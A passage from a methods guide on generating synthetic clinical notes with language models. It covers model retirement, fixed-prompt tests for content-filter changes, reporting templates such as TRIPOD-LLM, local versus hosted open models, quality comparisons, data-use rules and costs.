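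OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, while Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 as the replacement, a model OpenAI will shut down in April 2027. A team following OpenAI's advice and a team following Microsoft's would therefore rerun the same pipeline on different models. If either team's new dataset contained fewer overdose notes, that team could not easily tell whether the model or the filter was responsible.

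Model retirement also affects studies of refusals. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in Health-ORSC-Bench, in August 2026, and it will retire Opus 4.5, which RefusalBench tested, on 22 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements of either model through Anthropic's API unless the company restores the models, which it says it hopes to do at some point.

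Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI states a minimum of six months for generally available models, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, from 14 October to 14 January. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to give less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons, so a team should plan on having only a few weeks.

The best use of that time is to run the same requests through the old and new models while both still work. If the old model refused 4 of 200 overdose prompts and the new one refuses 30, the team can report the difference and adjust its plan. Once the old model is gone, the team has only its saved results to compare against. A team that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't face this deadline.

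### Detecting a change with a fixed set of prompts

A team can look for filter changes by sending the same prompts, word for word, to the service before, during and after generation. The prompts should come from the real pipeline, and each should be about a different invented patient. The settings should match those of the main run, except that retries and fallback should be off.

The set has to be large enough to distinguish a change from chance. Suppose that the service normally refuses 2% of such prompts and the team wants to notice a rise to 10%. With n prompts, an alarm at k or more refusals and a refusal rate of p, the chance of an alarm is:

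1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n prompts fail. The calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently.

| Prompts in the set | Alarm if this many fail | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of noticing a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.0% | 61% |
| 54 | 4 | 2.3% | 80% |
| 65 | 4 | 4.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.4% | 88% |

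A set of 65 prompts is enough for a single check. At a 2% refusal rate, the team should expect about one refusal, and at 10%, six or seven. A set of 100 is better for repeated checks. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34% with 65 prompts and 4% with 100, if the checks were independent. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 100 notes would cost $8.80.

These numbers also depend on the team already knowing the normal rate. If it had to estimate both rates from two separate groups of prompts, it would need about 138 prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

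Reusing the same prompts lets researchers compare results one prompt at a time. If a filter always made the same decision about the same text, a single new refusal would reveal a change. If 8% of prompts had become blocked, a set of 36 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But Donoher's prompt failed only about 60% of the time, so one new refusal is not always enough to show a change. Running the set twice on the first day gives a rough idea of how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

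A general set of prompts can miss a change that affects only one condition. If overdoses make up 5% of the dataset, a representative set of 65 prompts will contain about three, and even a filter that blocked all three might not trigger the alarm. A team that cares about overdose notes needs a separate set of 65 or more prompts about overdoses, with its own normal refusal rate. It should also check the answers for missing doses or intentions, because a model change could soften the notes without increasing refusals.

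After an alarm, the team should immediately rerun the set and compare the current filter settings with the saved ones. If the settings match and the refusals persist, the team should pause generation and mark every note written since the last normal check. Weekly checks could leave up to a week of notes in doubt, which is a reason to check daily during a long run.

### What to report

Current guidelines cover much of the information needed to rerun a study but leave out the filter. The best known, TRIPOD-LLM, is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies that use language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to report the model's name and version, the generation settings, how they designed the prompts, and whether the data and code are available. Researchers must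 also describe how they handled missing or imbalanced data and give reasons for any data they omitted, which would reasonably include refused notes.

The checklist has no item for content filters, refusals, access path or region. It includes the date on which a study used a closed model, but only for evaluation studies. A methods study that presents a new synthetic dataset could therefore follow the checklist and still omit the date, which is the best clue to which filter was in place.

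Many papers omit even the basic items. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% the date of access, 41.1% the full prompts and 22.8% the number of attempts. Reporting did not clearly improve after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024, although five months was too short for most authors to have used it. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) proposes that trial reports replace the single algorithm version with a full specification of the intervention. For a hosted model, that specification could sensibly include the filter.

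The template below adds the missing items. Its example is an invented study in which a hospital team requested 2,000 discharge letters, one per call.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.5, version 2026-04-24; second model, Mistral Large 3, version 1 |
| Access path | Microsoft Azure for both models |
| Region | Sweden Central, with no routing to other regions |
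| Dates | 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| Filter settings | Custom policy, published with the dataset: self-harm blocked at high only, the other three categories at medium and high |
| Exemptions | None |
| Prompts | All templates and completed prompts published |
| Attempts | No retry after a blocked prompt; up to two after a blocked answer or model refusal; then one call to the second model; 2,074 calls in total |
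| Refusals on the first attempt | 48: 23 blocked prompts, 19 blocked answers and 6 model refusals |
| Filter category | 32 self-harm, 7 sexual content, 3 violence |
| Writer of each letter | Named in the dataset: 1,965 by GPT-5.5 and 29 by Mistral Large 3 |
| Softened answers | 8 overdose letters without the dose or the intent; kept and labelled |
| Missing items | 6 letters, listed with the intended diagnosis and the reason |
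| Fixed prompt test | 100 prompts on 2, 11 and 20 November; 2, 2 and 3 refused |

The team should also break the refusals down by condition:

| Condition | Requested | Refused on first attempt | Written by GPT-5.5 | Written by Mistral Large 3 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 200 | 36 (18%) | 170 | 24 | 6 |
| Child safeguarding | 300 | 9 (3%) | 295 | 5 | 0 |
| Routine surgery | 1,500 | 3 (0.2%) | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

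Reporting only the overall refusal rate of 2.4% would have hidden the 18% rate for overdoses. Users can also see from the breakdown that writing style may hint at the type of case, since the second model wrote 12% of the delivered overdose letters and none of the surgical ones. A later team can compare its own refusal rates with these. If a rerun with the same model, prompts and saved policy lost 90 of the 200 overdose letters on the first attempt, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and a changed filter would be one of the first things to suspect.

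## Generating the text with a locally hosted open model

A team can avoid a provider's filter by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. No outside company then receives a prompt about an overdose, but the team has to pay for the hardware, maintain it and prevent misuse itself. Commercial models often score higher in published comparisons, although the gap in writing medical reports was small in the most direct test.

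Some of the studies below measured how well models write clinical text, while others used local models to search notes or extract information from them. None reports a refusal rate for synthetic notes.

### What local hosting changes

A locally hosted model runs without a provider's classifier, so filter blocks no longer occur. The model itself can still refuse, so a local pipeline still needs to search the output for refusals and check it against a list of required facts.

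The model also stays the same until the team replaces it. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which compares open and proprietary models for extracting clinical information, rates local models higher for reproducibility because a team can preserve the weights, prompts and software together.

A rerun may not produce identical text, even if the team removes the random element by making the model always choose its most probable next word. A different graphics card or software version can cause small numerical differences that change a word. The team should therefore record the exact model file, any compression, the software version and the hardware, and add them to the reporting template. *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026), which generated clinical records with three open models, reports its graphics cards and software version.

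Local hosting also lets a hospital process sensitive records without sending them to another company. *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (Wiest, Verhees and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 2, running on a hospital computer, could identify suicidal patients from 100 psychiatric admission notes. The best version was right 87.5% of the time but missed 17% of the suicidal patients. The task was extraction, not generation, and the model is now old, but the study shows that a hospital could process text about suicide on its own machine two years ago.

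### What local hosting leaves unchanged

Developers train many open models to refuse some requests, and the models still do so when run locally. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused about 85% of the hard self-harm prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench, more than the commercial GPT-5 did. A team that downloaded it to avoid Azure's filter could therefore still have requests refused by the model itself.

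Refusals also depend on the task. Kimi K2.6 refused most of the harmless protein research prompts that Weidener and colleagues tested, yet Park, Chen and Dettmers used the earlier Kimi 2.5 to build records of 5,602 medical encounters for *Synthetic Hospital* (2026). A pilot should therefore use the team's own note-writing prompts.

Local hosting does not correct a model's errors or biases either. A model that gives almost every patient the same allergy will do so wherever it is hosted.

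The team also becomes responsible for controlling misuse. A commercial provider monitors its customers for abuse, but nobody monitors a local server unless the team arranges it. Sensible precautions include restricting who can send prompts, logging every request and checking sensitive notes before release. The team might also let only approved researchers see overdose notes that give substances and doses. Some developers modify open models to remove their refusals, which makes these controls more important.

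### Renting an open model

Many teams use open models without hosting them. *Much Ado about Prompting*, which classified messages from experiments, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5 models through Together AI and OpenRouter, which sell access over the internet. This avoids buying hardware, but the prompts still go to an outside company, which may add a filter. In *The Average Patient*, a cloud filter removed many of Llama 3.3's replies. Running a downloaded copy of the model would have avoided that filter.

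A host can also withdraw a model. By 29 May 2026, OpenRouter no longer offered one of the three models that Weidener and colleagues used to judge refusals, and Amazon Bedrock had cut off their access to another after more than 30 days without use. They replaced both and warn readers to be careful when comparing scores from the old and new panels. With downloaded copies, they could have kept the original judges.

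As a middle option, a team can rent a bare server with a graphics card and install the model on it. The team then controls the model version and any filter, but real notes would still be on another company's computers.

### Rewriting millions of notes

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* is the largest test of local generation. It used three small open models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to reword 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a research collection of de-identified US hospital records. The models rewrote every note twice, once as a whole and once in chunks of about 150 words. This took about 1,800 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 graphics cards and produced 9.1 billion words.

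The researchers then trained programs on either the original or the rewritten notes. The two worked about equally well for predicting hospital deaths, readmissions and billing groups, but rewriting whole notes lowered the F1 score for assigning detailed diagnosis codes by 4% to 10%. Rewriting the notes in chunks closed much of that gap.

A small fact-check of five notes, each longer than 2,000 words, suggests why. Llama preserved 31% of the original facts when it rewrote the whole note at once and 79% when it worked in chunks. However, the share of its statements that the original supported fell from 90% to 87% with chunking. A model that sees only one chunk can invent a plausible explanation for something that another chunk explains differently.

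A general loss of detail is a simpler explanation for the omissions than a softening of sensitive content. The five kinds of medical concept that the models omitted most often included mental processes, but also medical devices and genes, which are hardly sensitive. The models also misread blood pressure as breathing rate and invented names where MIMIC had removed them. A provider's filter could not have caused any of these faults, because the models ran locally.

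The rewritten notes were still useful as extra training data. Adding them raised the F1 score on real notes from 0.04 to 0.10 for 391 diagnosis codes that each appeared only ten times, though the program remained poor at recognising those codes.

### Comparing the quality of generated notes

The most direct comparison of open and commercial models is *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 4,212 medical reports in English and French and used a language model to turn each one into a list of facts. Other models then wrote a report from each list, which the team compared with the original.

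The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the two reports share, from 0 to 1.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (commercial; 50 reports only) | – | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| MedGemma (medical) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.66 |
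| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MediPhi (medical) | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, almost matched GPT-5 and slightly beat open models several times its size. Specialized medical training did not reliably help. Adding three examples to the prompt often helped more than choosing a larger model. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.53 to 0.66, about level with Llama 3 70B without examples.

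Nine doctors and trainees gave the generated reports an average overall rating of 4.6 out of 5. That is encouraging, but the task was easier than inventing a patient, because the models received facts from a finished report and most of the originals were polished case reports from journals. The average rating also doesn't distinguish harmless slips from dangerous omissions.

Other comparisons favour commercial models more clearly. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a language model judged discharge summaries for factual accuracy and completeness, scoring GPT-5 mini at 4.84 out of 5 and Llama 3.3 70B at 4.50. Llama 3.1 70B, however, led on overlap with the reference summaries. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) found a wider gap with much older open models. Mistral and Llama 2 often produced repetitive or fabricated text, and Google's Gemini 1.5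 Pro did best.

A hospital can narrow the gap by training an open model on its own notes. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) did this with Mixtral 8×7B at a Swiss hospital. They trained it separately for chemotherapy, heart attack and related emergencies, and back pain, using between 1,028 and 1,920 real notes for each. Nine doctors scored the output on a scale from 9 to 45. The median score was 28 with instructions alone, 32 with four examples and 33 after training. Much larger models without this training scored about 30.

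Most of that gain came from the examples, which take almost no effort to add. The doctors often disagreed with one another, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. A team should try examples first, especially because a model trained on real notes might reproduce details from them and would be harder to share.

*Synthetic Hospital* used an open model, Kimi, to help create records of invented patients. Doctors distinguished these records from real ones only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. However, Park and colleagues took most of the clinical content from medical exam questions, and Kimi added the patient profiles, timelines and links between visits. The doctors' result therefore reflects the whole pipeline more than Kimi's ability to invent a case.

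These comparisons don't separate self-harm or safeguarding notes from the rest, and they predate the leading commercial models of December 2026. A team can fill both gaps by giving 100 of its own specifications to one local and one commercial model and asking clinicians to score the notes without knowing which model wrote them.

### Two Mistral-7B studies that tested other tasks

Two 2026 studies used a local Mistral-7B model to write synthetic notes, but neither set out to measure how good the writing was.

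Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, used a Mistral model on one H100 to generate 500 notes across 20 specialties for testing search programs. The notes were unusually alike. Their lengths had a standard deviation of 26 tokens, compared with 143 for a collection of medical transcriptions. The search program that did best on the transcriptions scored 0.77 on them and 0.29 on the generated notes, where 1 means the right document always came first. The similarity between notes probably made the right one harder to find.

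Hosted models can also produce notes with little variety. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) used Google's hosted Gemini 3.7 Flash to write German discharge letters. When the model was asked for 100 letters without patient profiles, all of them were about cardiology, and the patients had only 14 different ages. When ordinary code first chose each patient's characteristics, the letters covered 61 ages and many more diagnoses. Mikkelsen's prompts specified only the specialty, so more detailed patient profiles might have produced more varied notes.

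The other study, *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026), compared Mistral-7B with GPT-4.1 on extracting mentions of exercise from Austrian patients' messages. The researchers could not justify sending real messages to GPT-4.1, so they used Mistral to write 100 synthetic ones, with real messages as a guide.

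| Task on the synthetic notes | Mistral-7B, F1 | GPT-4.1, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a note mentions activity | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Find the type of activity | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Find how long it lasted | 0.48 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly better only at finding durations, which appeared in just five notes. The researchers had tuned the prompts for Mistral, which may have hurt GPT-4.1's performance. GPT-4.1 mostly missed housework and gardening, which the prompt's examples did not mention. The results are weak evidence of which model would write the better note.

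The gap can be larger on other extraction tasks. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* found that the open models did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat on radiology reports.

### Rules for MIMIC and hospital records

If a pipeline starts from real notes, data-use rules may limit where the model can run. Researchers who use MIMIC sign an agreement not to share access to the data. Sending a note to an ordinary commercial API could break that agreement, even though the note doesn't name the patient.

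An approved cloud service can satisfy the rules. The million-note study did all its rewriting on local models in a secure environment, but checked facts with Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. According to the paper, this followed the guidelines of PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, and complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A consumer chatbot would not have given the same notes that protection.

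Before sending real records to a cloud service, a team should confirm four points:

- The data owner's current rules allow that service for this dataset.
- The contract prevents the provider from training models on the notes.
- The provider's staff will not read the prompts, or the data owner has agreed that they may.
- The storage period and location meet the conditions of the ethics approval.

The default review and storage terms at Microsoft and Anthropic, described earlier, may fail these checks.

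Hospitals may be stricter with their own records. Wiesmüller and colleagues masked personal details in the diabetes messages and still kept them off the cloud for legal and ethical reasons. Burn and colleagues also masked identifying details, obtained ethics approval and kept all the work inside the hospital. These decisions concerned particular projects, so they don't show that every cloud service would be unlawful in Austria or Switzerland.

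The rules that apply to a real note still apply after a model rewrites it. The million-note paper states that rephrasing real notes "forfeits privacy protection", so a team should protect the output as carefully as the originals.

Notes written from an invented specification avoid most of these restrictions. As a compromise, a pipeline can use short excerpts from real records. Frydman-Gani and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B psychiatric phrases that the team had checked for identifying details, rather than the records themselves. Where the model runs matters less when a prompt contains so little patient information, although a hosted model's filter could still block a phrase about suicide.

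### What 100,000 notes would cost

For a single project of 100,000 notes, a commercial API usually costs less than buying a server. Running a model locally is cheaper if the team already has suitable hardware or expects to generate many more notes.

The API estimate uses the earlier example of 6,000 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer, and allows for notes that fail quality checks. Lehmann and Werthebach generated 1,150 letters and kept 1,019, after discarding 40 with broken placeholders and 91 that might have leaked unlabelled personal details. At that rate, 100,000 usable notes require about 112,900 attempts.

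The computing time is harder to predict. The million-note study produced six versions of each note, about 27.6 million rewrites in total, in 1,800 hours, or 6.5 hours per 100,000 rewrites on one H100. A larger model with longer prompts would be much slower, so the table's estimate is 150 hours. One H100 is enough for some fairly large models. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* ran GPT-OSS-120B on a single card, but Qwen3-235B needed four.

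The hardware, electricity and staff costs are illustrative and assume $40,000 for a server, one kilowatt of power at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and $80 an hour for an engineer. Setup takes the engineer 20 hours for an API pipeline, 100 for a new server or 40 for an existing one. Clinicians review 1,000 sampled notes at the earlier rate of $3 each.

| Cost | Fable 5.2, with 5% refused and sent to Opus 5 | Opus 5.5, with no refusals | New local server | Existing local server |
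|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls, including discarded notes | $10,020 | $4,970 | $0 | $0 |
| Hardware | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Electricity | $0 | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Engineer | $1,600 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| Clinician review | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $14,620 | $9,570 | $51,030 | $6,230 |

On these assumptions, a new server would become cheaper than Opus 5.5 after about 940,000 notes, and cheaper than Fable 5.2 after about 460,000. If the pipeline made three similar calls per note, the server would become cheaper than Opus 5.5 after about 310,000 notes, because the API bill would triple while the price of the server stayed the same. Repairs, idle time and later upgrades would delay the break-even point.

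Small differences in quality can outweigh differences in computing prices. If clinicians had to rewrite one more note in every 100 with a local model, at 15 minutes each, the full set of 100,000 notes would cost an extra $15,000. Reviewing the full set would cost $300,000 with any model. The pilot should therefore measure how many notes need correction before the team compares computing prices.

The million-note team could rewrite millions of notes locally, but the cost of Gemini limited its fact-check to 25 of them. Checking one long note against its original sometimes took more than 500 API calls.

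### Choosing a local, commercial or mixed design

A team choosing between a local model and a commercial API should first consider where its data comes from, because a legal restriction can rule out an otherwise better option. If the team works only with invented patients, it can weigh refusals, quality and cost more freely.

A mixed design uses both a commercial API and a local model. If the local model writes only the notes that the API refuses, its style can reveal the condition, as can happen with any fallback. Ideally, each model's share of the notes should be the same for every condition.

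A team can also have a hosted model write letters with placeholders for personal details, as Lehmann and Werthebach did, and fill them in locally. The hosted model still receives the diagnosis, so this does not prevent refusals over self-harm.

| Question | Choose a commercial API if | Choose a local model if | Consider a mixed design if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the topic? | A pilot produces few refusals or softened notes | Filter blocks continue after the team has tried settings and approved access | Both models can write the same share of every condition |
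| What is the source data? | The patients are invented, or the data owner approves the service | Real notes must stay inside the hospital | Staff can reduce records to short, checked phrases before using the API |
| What quality does the project need? | Clinicians find that the local model makes too many errors | Clinicians rate its notes as good enough | A local model can write the drafts and a commercial model can check those about invented patients |
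| How many notes are needed? | The project is small and the team has no server | The team has a server or expects to write about a million notes | The local model can write most of each condition and the API a fixed share |
| Must others rerun the pipeline? | Sharing the finished notes is enough | Others need the same model and settings | The team can save all the text and limit exact reruns to the local part |
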